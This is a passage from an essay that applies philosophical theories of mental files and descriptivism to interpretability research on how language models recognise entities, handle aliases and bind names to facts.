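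The known-entity feature responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature responds to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to "Turquoise Submarine". It also responds to the slight misspelling "Michael Joordan", which the model may have read as someone else's name. In Qwen, by contrast, most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same neuron as the correct spelling.

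These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions. When they changed the weights so that no component could add this feature's direction to the residual stream, refusals became much rarer. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The increases were large, at about twice the size of the activation.

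The known-entity and unknown-entity features act partly through attention. The heads that extract attributes attend more to the names of known entities than to the names of unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-entity feature at a known name made these heads attend to it less, and increasing the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. So these features help control whether the model looks up an entity's attributes.

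This feature marks whether the model can recall facts about an entity, which is a fact about the model's record and not about the entity. LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine" have little else in common, and the feature is the same for all three, so it couldn't help anyone pick out one of them. If Google had trained Gemma on texts that never mentioned James, the feature would presumably not respond to his name, but James himself would be no different. Similarly, noticing that one of Perry's cards has writing on it adds no information about the woman from Ottumwa.

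A descriptivist might answer that clusters can be large or small, and that the feature may register how many descriptions a name brings up. This is a better answer than saying that the feature represents fame, which is a property of James, because fame and having a record don't always go together. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, discussed below, found signs of recognition in a model that could answer no questions about the athletes it recognised. The number of descriptions is still a fact about the model's store, but it doesn't show whether the store is a file or a cluster.

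### Recognition without facts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how familiarity with an entity affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about it. When the model acts as an assistant, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. Features for familiar entities suppress them, so the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. When the researchers activated the features for familiar entities on the Batkin question, the model named a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess.

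When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features for familiar entities were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model responded that it couldn't answer. Familiarity with his name had apparently led the model to treat the question as one it could answer. We would expect this if the familiarity signal belongs to the record as a whole and not to the particular fact requested.

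Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on twelve models to measure recognition, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. The probes could tell real from invented in every model family. The probe's score also rose with the number of people who had looked the entity up on Polish Wikipedia in the models with extra training on Polish text, but hardly at all in Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Recognition can thus be a matter of degree, which is consistent with a store that grows with exposure. Some of the signal may come from how natural a name looks, because a classifier that saw only the letters of the names also separated real from invented fairly well, though worse than the probes.

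Brzezinka then changed the activations of Gemma-4-12B along the direction that separates well-known athletes from unfamiliar ones. Moving them towards "unfamiliar" raised the model's refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Moving them towards "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random changes of the same size produced only garbled text. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their activations also distinguished real entities from invented ones. Recognising entities is therefore separate from refusing to discuss unfamiliar ones, and training may produce the first without the second.

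Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), provides the clearest case of recognition without facts. A measure of how widely activity spreads across an MLP layer separated famous from obscure real athletes almost perfectly in Bielik models of every size. But by a strict standard, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, gave no correct answers about the 42 famous athletes, while the largest gave 19. The smallest model had some information about these people, even if only that their names were familiar, but none it could use to answer correctly.

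There is also evidence that refusals can change while the facts a model knows do not. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal. Most of the refusals turned into invented answers, but correct answers stayed correct. The refusal direction controls how the answer begins, and the knowledge behind the answer is elsewhere in the model.

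### Concept cells in the human brain

The idea of a grandmother cell goes back to the 1960s, when neuroscientists Jerome Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski separately suggested something like it. Evidence came much later, from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a neuron that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, other neurons responded to Saddam Hussein's picture and to his written and spoken name, or to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. Researchers call such neurons concept cells because they seem to respond to the person and not to any particular image.

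These neurons are less exclusive than the examples suggest. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a neuron that responded to an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* It also reports that when a patient sees two things paired, a neuron that responded to one can begin to respond to the other within hours. Many cells must also stand for each familiar person, because researchers record from only a tiny sample of a patient's neurons and would almost never find an Aniston neuron if there were only one.

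In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units, each a neuron or a small group of neurons, from 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name. One unit responded to "Professor Elger", a co-author of the study. The patients learned a short story built around the pictures and then retold it from memory. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells became more active in the seconds before the patient saw the picture, with nothing on the screen to prompt them.

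A concept cell can therefore become active when a person merely recalls someone. Its response also seems to stay the same from one story to the next. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* found that 97 per cent of the responsive neurons didn't change their response between two stories about the same person or place while patients were learning them, and 100 per cent didn't while patients were recalling them. The cell is something like a label that stays the same while the information around it changes. Entity cells have passed no such test. But researchers can examine and change any neuron in a language model, so they have better evidence that a given neuron affects recall than these recordings provide.

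### A label or a detector for a name

On the file view, an entity cell would be a good candidate for a file's label. It seems to hold few facts itself, because the attributes come out of later layers. Suppressing it makes the facts about one entity inaccessible without removing them from the weights, and activating it makes them accessible even without a name. A cluster of descriptions has no obvious part that would do this. If Obama were only a collection of attributes, damaging one should weaken recall slightly, and supplying one should narrow the candidates without identifying him.

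The neuron may simply detect a name in its various spellings and start the process that adds what the model associates with that name to the residual stream. This would explain why such neurons are in early layers, why some pairs of names that end alike share a neuron, and the *Cars* example. Storing facts under a name is efficient whether or not the model represents the thing named. A printed encyclopedia also files facts under names, but its alphabetical tabs don't refer to the people listed under them.

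The two explanations differ over what should happen without the name. A file on Obama should open for "the 44th president of the United States", or for a later "he", just as it does for "Obama". This is doubtful for the entity cells because they are in such early layers. When LLaMA 2 7B identified "the performer of Imagine", Lennon became detectable at layer 9 on average, in a network of about the same depth as Qwen2.5-7B. A neuron in layer 2 is computed well before that. Features like the one for Rosalind Franklin, which are in a middle layer and respond to descriptions, are better candidates for labels for people. But we don't know whether the model's recall of facts about her depends on that feature, as its recall of facts about Obama depends on his neuron.

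Changing the facts about an entity is a limited test of whether a neuron stands for it. Suppose researchers edited the weights so that the model placed Obama's birth in Kenya, and found that his neuron still responded to his name. The neuron would pass Perry's test of a card that survives its revisions, but so would a neuron that only detects the name, because it acts before the model retrieves any facts. A name with two bearers would make a better test. "Georgia", which names both a country and an American state, is on Yona and colleagues' list, with a neuron in layer 1 that passes the suppression test. If the same neuron leads to both sets of facts, and later layers use the context to choose between them, then it is a neuron for the name. If the model has one neuron for the country and another for the state, those neurons stand for the places.

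## Two names for one thing

The puzzle of one thing with two names is older than the puzzle of an ambiguous name like "Georgia". The French DJ David Guetta also releases records as Jack Back. Suppose Nora owns records under both names and thinks that two people made them. This is a Frege case. In *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira 2014), Recanati says that learning the two are the same is learning that two of one's files refer to the same object.

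An alternative explanation is that Nora associates different descriptions with the two names. File theorists answer that she could have the same information under both names, as in the case of the moths, and still wonder whether they belonged to the same man. Descriptivists reply that "is called Jack Back" is itself a description, so her information would still differ. But the two theories lead to different predictions about what happens once Nora learns that both names belong to one man.

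### Merging and linking

Strawson's machine would merge its cards on Guetta and Jack Back into one. Recanati thinks that accepting an identity only links the two files, so both remain and information can flow between them.

His first reason is that people often accept an identity without being sure of it. If Nora's friend was wrong about Jack Back, a merged file would mix facts about two men, and she might no longer know which file each fact came from. If the files are only linked, she can drop the link. The second reason is that the files are different ways of thinking of the man, and someone can need both. Recognising a man on stage as Guetta doesn't make the visual file useless. Merging makes more sense for encyclopedia entries, of which Recanati allows only one per object.

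*Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework* (Recanati, 2013) also describes an intermediate option called partial merging, in which the thinker opens a third file, moves all the consistent information into it, and keeps the old two. Recanati's example, adapted from Ángel Pinillos, is about Venus and its two old names, Hesperus and Phosphorus. A concert promoter could similarly say, "I was deciding whether to book both Guetta and Jack Back, but when I learned the truth I rang his agent." The two names express how the promoter used to think, and "his" draws on the new file.

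For a language model, a file would be a store of facts that a name leads to. Suppose a model has read a lot about Guetta under his usual name. The possible arrangements lead to different answers:

| How the model stores him | A question uses "Jack Back" to ask for a fact learned under "Guetta" | Someone teaches the model a new fact about "Jack Back" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One file with both names | It answers as well as it does for "Guetta" | The fact is available under "Guetta", but not under other DJs' names |
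| Two linked files | It can answer, but needs the identity as an extra step | The fact is available under "Guetta" through the same extra step |
| Two unlinked files | It fails or guesses | Nothing changes under "Guetta" until something supplies the identity |
| A shared cluster of descriptions | It answers if "Jack Back" brings up enough of the cluster | The fact spreads to "Guetta", and partly to similar DJs |

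It is hard to distinguish the first two rows using answers alone. The extra step should lower accuracy, because models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. The last row differs from the first mainly in how it applies to other people, since a cluster should respond to anyone who fits much of it, while a file belongs to one man.

A wrong answer about Jack Back does not by itself show that a model has two files. The name may never have appeared in its training data, in which case the model has one file on Guetta and nothing under "Jack Back". A Frege case requires information under each name. The best evidence would be one fact that the model can give only when asked about Guetta and another that it can give only when asked about Jack Back.

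### Do the names lead to the same place?

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues tested whether mentions of the same entity produce similar activations even when the names differ. They gave GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 164,500 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. When these models process a name, they can't use the words after it, so the researchers repeated each sentence and recorded the activation at the last token of the name in the second copy.

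They then averaged the activations for each entity to get a centre, and assigned every mention to the nearest centre. The score for an entity combines two shares:

purity = share of the cluster that belongs to its most common entity
inverse purity = share of the entity's mentions that land in its own cluster
F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose ten sentences mention Guetta, six by that name and four as Jack Back. If the six form one cluster with nobody else's mentions and the four go elsewhere, purity is 1, inverse purity is 0.6, and F1 is 0.75.

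This score is meaningless in a space with too many dimensions. Random vectors scored 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2 7B's activations, but 0.01 in 20 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced all the activations to 20 dimensions. Llama 2 7B still scored about 0.9, and adding more dimensions helped little, so the information about which entity a mention refers to fits into about 20 dimensions. That information was clearest about a fifth of the way through the layers.

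They measured two kinds of difficulty. A name is ambiguous if several things share it, as with "Oxford", and an entity has varied names if those names look very different from one another. Averaged over the levels of difficulty, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on varied ones. Word vectors that ignore context scored 0.35 and 0.61. The models are therefore far better than fixed vectors at distinguishing things that share a name, but their advantage on varied names is much smaller, and GPT-2 has almost none. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the representations of the two Georgias overlap, but by layer 8 they are clearly separate, so later layers can distinguish them whatever an early neuron responds to.

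Scores fell in every model when an entity's names had almost nothing in common, with a difference above 0.8. The difference is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, whose other name is Taugrés. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are also in this difficult range, at 0.83. In later layers, the representations of an entity's names became less alike again, and Llama 2 7B's score on varied names fell from about 0.82 to 0.64. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with representing the names alike.

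I don't think these clusters show that the models have files. The method that reduced the activations to 20 dimensions uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities, so, like a probe, it shows what a researcher can extract. A more serious problem is that the model had already read the whole sentence. Sentences about Guetta are mostly about dance music, whichever name they use. That alone could make their activations similar, so a model that only kept descriptions would produce clusters too.

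Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for identity. They put an entity's activation in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where the wrong option was the entity with the most similar activations, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With activations from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore often, though not always, distinguish similar things. Accuracy was only slightly higher for entities with cleaner clusters, with a correlation of 0.18.

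### The same question under another name

If two names lead to the same stored information, the answers should agree. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where their headquarters were, using each organisation's various names. For 20 organisations with similar names, an average of 71 per cent of the answers matched the most common one. For 20 with very different names, the average was 39 per cent. The wrong dates were often close. For example, the model gave 1847 as the founding date of the "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for the "Brothers of Holy Cross". This is what we would expect if the model were estimating the date from a general impression of the organisation, since a single stored date would have given the same answer for both names.

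In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. Wikipedia has redirect pages, which take a reader who looks up "Jack Back" to the article on David Guetta. They used these pages to collect 15,888 pairs of questions about the same fact, one using the article's title and the other using another name. When they asked Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, it correctly answered "DJ", but when they asked for Jack Back's, it answered "actor".

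In a pilot with the same model, 23.7 per cent of pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. This understates the problem, because the model got nearly half of the pairs wrong under both names. Going by the paper's counts, when Pythia-12B was right under the title, it was wrong under the other name about 40 per cent of the time. The reverse is rarer. For example, the model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but gave the right sport, football, when the question called him Pepillo II.

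The main test covered 13 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. All of them changed some answers when only the name changed. Spelling differences, such as a missing accent, caused the fewest problems, which fits the finding that most spellings of Obama's name activate the same neuron in Qwen. Aliases and abbreviations caused the most. Models often failed on questions about "NYT" that they could answer about "The New York Times". Longer versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they contain familiar parts. Within a family, larger models tended to be more consistent.

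These failures could mean either that a model has two files or that it simply hasn't learned the second name. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentions each entity, both under any name and under the particular name in the question. If each name had a separate store, only the count for that name should matter. If the names shared one store, we would expect the total to matter more. For alternative names in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with the total after controlling for the count of the particular name, and 0.064 with that name's count after controlling for the total. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the corresponding correlations were 0.065 for the total and 0.114 for the particular name. Both counts therefore seem to matter.

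The correlations are small, and the total could matter even without a shared store. Many texts that mention Jack Back also mention Guetta, so a model can learn some facts under both names. Facts about famous people may also be easier to guess. Still, the result is hard to explain if each name leads to a completely separate store.

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names belonged together, for example whether "NYT" is an initialism for "The New York Times". It accepted 33 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 71 per cent of the false ones, so overall it did barely better than guessing. It did no better on spelling variants, where the models' answers were most consistent. This is compatible with the mental-file theory, on which facts in one file combine without a belief that they concern the same thing. But Pythia-12B is an older model that wasn't trained to answer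 questions, and some of the false pairs differed from true ones by a single letter, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

### A fact learned under one name

All of these tests depend on what happened to be in the training text. To find out whether a fact passes from one name to another, researchers would have to teach it under one name only. Studies that add facts through further training can easily fail to test this. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025), for instance, used 126 questions to test whether models had kept new facts. The questions shared no words with those used in training, except essential names. That suited the study's purpose, but a model could pass even if it stored facts separately under each name. There seems to be no published experiment that teaches a fact under one name and asks for it under another.

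Such an experiment could use invented people, like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, and give each one two names. For half of the people, the training texts would include various statements that both names belong to the same person. For the other half, the texts would never connect the names. The researchers would then train the model on a new fact under the second name, in several wordings, and ask the model for that fact using the first name. They would also ask about another person with a nearly identical biography. If the model gave the new fact for that person too, it would be storing the fact with a kind of person and not with one individual.

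To find out whether a model has one merged file or two linked ones, researchers could tell it that the two names belong to different people after all, and ask which facts go with which name. A model with linked files should be able to sort the facts by name. A merged file would have lost that information, unless each fact was stored with the name it came with.

Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine a newly taught fact only with one they already knew. If models treat an identity like any other fact, a model taught something new about Jack Back should apply it to Guetta only if it knew from its original training that they are the same man. If the two names already share a file, the model doesn't need to combine facts.

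### Aliases in an agent's memory

Some AI agents also keep an external store of statements that they can search later. These stores contain actual records that software can merge or keep apart, so the choice is the same as for Strawson's machine. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests them on facts that change, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. When a new statement updates an old one, the store has to detect this. The first statement gives the subject's full name, and later ones use short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The table gives the percentage of 468 questions for which the top search result was the current statement.

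| How the store matches a new statement to an old one | Full names throughout | Short forms after the first mention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks for the exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Compares the meaning of whole statements | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Looks for similar spelling | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Uses a list of names and their short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Knows the right match (for comparison) | 97.9 | 82.7 |

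Matching the name in the question as well as those in the statements raised the figure for similar spelling from 71.4 to 83.1. In a smaller test with 150 facts, three existing memory systems also did worse with short forms. When a model answered from what each system returned, its accuracy fell from 72 to 50 per cent with an older release of Mem0, from 59 to 43 with Graphiti, and from 83 to 60 with LangMem.

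Short forms are easy aliases to match because they share letters with the full name. But comparing spellings would not connect "Jack Back" with "David Guetta". A store would need an entry recording that they are the same person, much as Nora needs to be told.

Merging is risky here too. Some stores overwrite the old statement when they find a match, and Murshed points out that they can't recover from a false match. Others mark the old statement as out of date but keep it, so they can undo a false match. Graphiti works this way, but its default search ignores the marks. When Murshed made the search respect them, the model's accuracy with full names rose from 59 to 89 per cent.

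### Somebody else's two files

Even someone who has always known that David Guetta is Jack Back may have to think about Nora, who doesn't know it. "Nora believes that David Guetta is French" may be true while "Nora believes that Jack Back is French" is false, although both names refer to the same man. Philosophers call a context opaque if replacing one name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

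Recanati explains this with indexed files. An indexed file is a pair ⟨f, S⟩, where f is a file and S is the person whose way of thinking it stands for. Someone who knows that Guetta is Jack Back has their own file on him, and can also have two files indexed to Nora, one for each name. Information flows freely through links between a person's own files, but it must not flow freely through links to an indexed file. If Nora's Jack Back file contains "is American", the other person can add only "Nora believes that he is American" to their own file on Guetta. Otherwise they would credit Nora with everything they know, or start to share her mistakes.

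We can have a file indexed to another person without having a corresponding file of our own. Le Verrier, who predicted Neptune, also predicted a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. We can still truly say that he expected its discovery to make him famous, because we are using a file indexed to him.

Reports of belief often mix two points of view. Recanati borrows a case from Daniel Morgan in which pupils trick a substitute teacher by answering to each other's names. Daniel warns his classmates that the teacher has a chart of names and photographs, and says, "She knows that I am Daniel." Here "I" expresses Daniel's way of thinking of himself, but what he says is true only if the teacher can connect his face with his name. Similarly, someone can say "Nora thinks Guetta is American" and mean only that she thinks this of the man, whatever name she knows him by. A test of opaque contexts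 therefore has to make clear whose way of thinking the report is meant to capture.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested BERT (2018) and the largest GPT-2 (2019) on sentence pairs that used a name and a description for the same thing, rather than two names. One of "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can be true and the other false, because she may not know that he went to space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. They trained a probe to tell from the models' activations whether two such sentences were equivalent.

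The probe was always right on simple sentences, but it could succeed just by noticing verbs such as "want". Wu and colleagues then joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb, and changed the wording in only one clause. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 for BERT, where guessing gives 50. The result is mostly of historical interest because current models are far more capable. The probe also had to work from a single vector for each sentence, so the information may have been elsewhere.

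A better test would ask the model about Nora in words. A story would say that Rolf Adler, a musician invented so that the model couldn't answer from memory, also records as Tom Finch. Nora has read that Adler is Danish but doesn't know that he is Finch. The model would then answer three questions. Is Tom Finch Danish? Does Nora think that Tom Finch is Danish? Would she think so if someone told her that Finch is Adler? The right answers are yes, no (or at least not yet) and yes. A model that had only merged the two names would probably get the second question wrong, and a model that had never connected them would get the first wrong.

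Language models may already have some of the machinery for this. The router that Steele and colleagues found, which selects reality, a painting or someone's belief, works somewhat like Recanati's index, but each thing in their texts had only one name. Researchers could use the story about Adler to look for a component that links the two names, and remove it only where the model is working out what Nora believes. If the model has indexed files, its answer to the third question should change and its answer to the first should stay the same.

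## Whether an activation vector is only a description in another form

Binding identifiers, entity cells and features for individuals all work by changing a vector of a few thousand numbers. A descriptivist can accept the results of every experiment on them and still use this fact against file theory. If a model represents Alice only as a point in a space whose directions encode properties, then having Alice's vector seems to be the same as having a list of her properties.

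### A list of properties

The strongest version of the argument starts from what researchers can read from an activation. Probes find directions for properties, and a sparse autoencoder turns the whole activation into a list of features, each with a strength. The later layers receive nothing else from that token except its position in the text, so they would treat two identical activations the same way. Whatever makes Alice's vector a representation of Alice must therefore be on the list, including binding identifiers, which Feng and Steinhardt also found as directions. A container separate from its contents would make no difference to anything the model does.

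Most of this is right, but the step from a list of properties to a description is weak, because a mental file also holds a list of properties. According to Goodman's *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*, a descriptive thought uses general concepts arranged to pick out whatever satisfies them. A list containing "tall" and "owns a bicycle" doesn't by itself amount to the description "the tall person who owns a bicycle". The list could equally be what the model has stored about someone it identifies in another way. To tell which it is, we have to look at how the model uses the vector.

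### Two people with the same belongings

Suppose that Alice and Bob each own a bicycle and a hat. Give each of them a vector of four numbers, two for the belongings and two for an identifier:

Alice = (1, 1; 1, 0)
Bob = (1, 1; 0, 1)

Attention compares a query with each vector by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A query for someone with a bicycle and a hat is (1, 1; 0, 0), and a query for Alice's identifier is (0, 0; 1, 0). If Alice sells her bicycle, her vector becomes (0, 1; 1, 0).

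| Query | Alice | Bob | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belongings, before the sale | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Identifier, before the sale | 1 | 0 | Alice |
| Belongings, after the sale | 1 | 2 | Bob |
| Identifier, after the sale | 1 | 0 | Alice |

Searching by belongings can't separate the two people before the sale, and it finds the wrong one afterward. Searching by identifier finds Alice both times. This is how a file should behave according to the theory, although the vector is still only a list of four numbers.

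A descriptivist can reply that the identifier is one more vote in the cluster. Whether that is right depends on how much weight the query gives the identifier. Let the query be (1, 1; w, 0), where w is that weight, and suppose that Alice has lost k of her two belongings. She scores 2 − k + w and Bob scores 2, so the query retrieves her only if w is greater than k. With a weight of 1, losing one belonging produces a tie, and losing both makes Bob the winner. With any weight above 2, the query retrieves Alice whatever she loses. So a cluster and a file can be made of the same vectors, and which one the model has depends on how much the later layers rely on the identifier.

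The division into two pairs of numbers is only for convenience. Rotating every vector and every query in the same way would leave all the scores unchanged, but each of the four numbers could then mix belongings with identifier. A real model's activations look more like the rotated version. A direction counts as an identifier because later layers use it to match one activation with another, whichever way it points.

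The descriptivist is right that something has to differ between Alice and Bob for a transformer to tell them apart. If they had exactly the same four numbers, they would tie on every query, and only the positions of the words could separate them. So Recanati's claim that two files can differ only in being two doesn't carry over to a transformer's activations. The dispute is about whether the difference has to be a description.

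### Descriptions that mention causes and names

The double swap counts against reading the identifier as "the second one mentioned", but a descriptivist can choose a subtler description.

In a note to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the observation that if any theory of reference is true, some description theory must be trivially true. For example, if a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to the present one, then "the person at the start of the chain that led to this use" is a description that fits exactly that person. David Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson all defended versions of causal descriptivism, the view that names work by such descriptions. Jackson's main argument starts from Kripke's own examples. People who hear the story of Gödel and Schmidt can say whom "Gödel" refers to, so, he argues, they must know, at least implicitly,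 what makes someone the bearer of the name. Whatever guides their verdict is the description, even if they couldn't put it into words. On a related view, metalinguistic descriptivism, the description is about the word itself, as in "the one called Alice".

In a model, the description would be something like "the one whose mention produced this vector". It stays true of Alice through sales, mistakes and double swaps. No result in this report so far could refute it, which should worry the descriptivist a little, because the description would fit Alice even if the model represented nothing about how the vector arose.

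Recanati objected that such views put the thinker's relation to the object into the thought. This objection weakened once he accepted that people can be sensitive to how they got their information. Lawlor, who pressed him on this, points out in *Files, Indexicals and Descriptivism* (2013) that the concession brings him close to Lewis. On Lewis's view, as Lawlor presents it, the description in the speaker's head settles what kind of rule the term follows, and facts about causes, which the speaker needn't represent, then settle what the term refers to.

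Recanati also asks how a thinker would pick out the thing that such a description mentions. If "I am tired" means "the thinker of this thought is tired", the thinker needs a way to think of this thought, and another description would raise the same question. John Perry analyses "I" in this way, and Lawlor replies on his behalf that the thinker needs no further description, because the thought itself is part of the content. A descriptivist about models could say the same about "this vector", which is present when the later layers use it. But then the chain of descriptions ends in something that functions by being present, without being described, and file theorists claim no more than that.

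### What would make a mark a description

A cloakroom attendant hangs a coat on hook 37 and gives the owner a ticket with the same number. "The coat on hook 37" is a true description, but the attendant can return the coat by matching the two numbers, without thinking of that description. If someone moved the coat to hook 12 and exchanged the owner's ticket for number 12, the owner would still get the right coat. The number matches the owner to the coat whether or not anyone uses it to describe the coat.

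Jackson might answer that the attendant's reliable behaviour shows an implicit grasp of the description. But by that standard every reliable matching process would involve descriptions, and descriptivism would no longer include any claim that file theorists deny. A stricter standard seems fairer, on which a mark in a system's representation is content that the system applies to a thing if the system goes wrong when the mark is false of the thing, or uses the mark to answer questions about it.

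By this standard, a binding identifier mostly isn't a description when the question is where Alice lives, because a false identifier causes no errors as long as the country carries a matching one. Other questions could give a different result. For example, an experimenter could ask who was mentioned first after a double swap. The answer "Bob" would mean that the model was treating the identifier as information about Bob's place in the text, while "Alice" would mean that it was getting the order from somewhere else. The same vector may therefore be a mere label for one question and a description for another. The models Bogdan and Lindsey studied did use stored information about the previous character to work out who came after whom, so order is sometimes a content in the full sense.

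The closest human comparison is Pylyshyn's claim, which Murez and Recanati discuss, that vision can pick out objects without describing them. A binding identifier is a less pure case of reference without description, because it is encoded in the activation and a probe can read it.

### Files that describe

The argument so far assumes that a file can't be about its object by description, which Goodman denies. Recanati and Robin Jeshion hold that a thought about an object is singular exactly when it uses a mental file on that object. Goodman accepts that a file survives changes and errors in its information, but argues that this shows only that the information as a whole doesn't determine what the file is about. One privileged description could still determine it while the rest of the information changes.

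The London police could have kept such a file on Jack the Ripper. They might have added a height, crossed out a profession and followed false leads for years, but it would have remained one file about whoever committed the murders. Someone who merely thinks that the winner of the next election will be the candidate with the most votes has no such file. Graeme Forbes, quoted in Goodman's survey, explains that this person isn't trying to keep track of anybody. But people can also try to keep track of someone they think of by description, as the police did with the Ripper.

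Coliva and Belleri (2013), in *Some observations on François Recanati's Mental Files*, find a similar problem in Recanati's treatment of "I". He says that information in a file shouldn't fix what the file is about. But in his account of how people understand each other's use of "I", the speaker's file and the hearer's file both contain the phrase "the person who utters this token of 'I'", which leads each of them to the right file. Coliva and Belleri grant that leading someone to a file is different from fixing its reference, but doubt that the distinction removes the problem. They also think that some information is essential to a file. A person who lost "the thinker of this thought" from their file on themselves would lose a fundamental way of identifying themselves, but would not lose one by losing their date of birth.

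The example of Alice and Bob can't distinguish a descriptive file from any other kind, because an entry with a weight above 2 could be either a privileged description or a label that describes nothing. Either way, the model finds Alice whatever happens to her belongings, and can't tell her from Bob once that entry is removed. Feng and Steinhardt's models likewise fell to chance when both pairs in a text had the same identifier, which shows that one element mattered more than the rest but not what kind of element it was.

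The lasting representations could still be descriptive files. A model might keep a stable record for "the author of *Beowulf*" and add what scholars say about the poet's religion and dates, while the record remains about whoever wrote the poem. Its record on Obama could look the same internally but refer to him in a different way, one that depends on facts outside the model.

### Filing without files

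In *Mental Filing*, Goodman and Gray drop the folder, which may be the part of the theory that causes trouble, and keep the relation between pieces of information that are together. They call this relation coordination. Two representations of an object are coordinated if the thinker may combine them without a premise that they concern the same object. "Cicero is bald" and "Cicero is well-read" are coordinated, but "Cicero is bald" and "Tully is well-read" are not.

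They argue that coordination belongs to the pair of representations and doesn't follow from what each is like separately. They compare it to a game of chess between Smith and Jones. A description of how Smith is playing that leaves out Jones, together with a description of how Jones is playing that leaves out Smith, wouldn't entail that the two are playing each other. In the same way, a filing cabinet represents two facts as being about one person because the cards are in the same drawer. Swapping the entire contents of the top and bottom drawers wouldn't change what the cabinet represents.

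The double swap nearly carries out this exchange as an experiment. The model's answers stay the same because they depend on which vectors match, and hardly at all on which particular vectors are used.

This seems to conflict with the rest of Goodman and Gray's account. In Feng and Steinhardt's scheme, the activations at "Alice" and "France" both carry number 0, and these two facts imply that the name and the country belong together. That resembles Frege's view, on which a thinker takes two thoughts to be about the same thing because each has the same further ingredient, a sense. Goodman and Gray consider an analogous reply about chess, that Smith and Jones are each playing in game G. They answer that, for mental files, moving everything from one file to another doesn't change what the thinker is entitled to infer, so being in a particular file isn't part of what the thinker represents. The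 same answer works for binding identifiers to the extent that the double swap changes nothing. Coordination then describes what the model represents, and the matching numbers are part of the mechanism that produces it.

Goodman and Gray also say that two representations are coordinated only if the thinker is disposed to combine them when that would be useful. The thinker must also be disposed to combine both with later information from a single source, such as watching a bird cross the sky. They imagine a creature that sorts incoming information at random. It would draw conclusions that look just like ours, but it would not be entitled to them, because its sorting has no connection with keeping track of anything.

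Most binding experiments test only for the disposition to combine. To test for the second condition, researchers could tell a model that Alice lives in France and plays the cello, add a new fact about her later, and check that the model combines it with both earlier facts. They could then repeat the test after swapping the identifiers on France and another person's country, Thailand. If the model also combined a later fact about Alice with Thailand, the swap would have moved Thailand into whatever the model uses to keep track of her. If not, the swap would have changed one answer without changing how the model keeps track of her.

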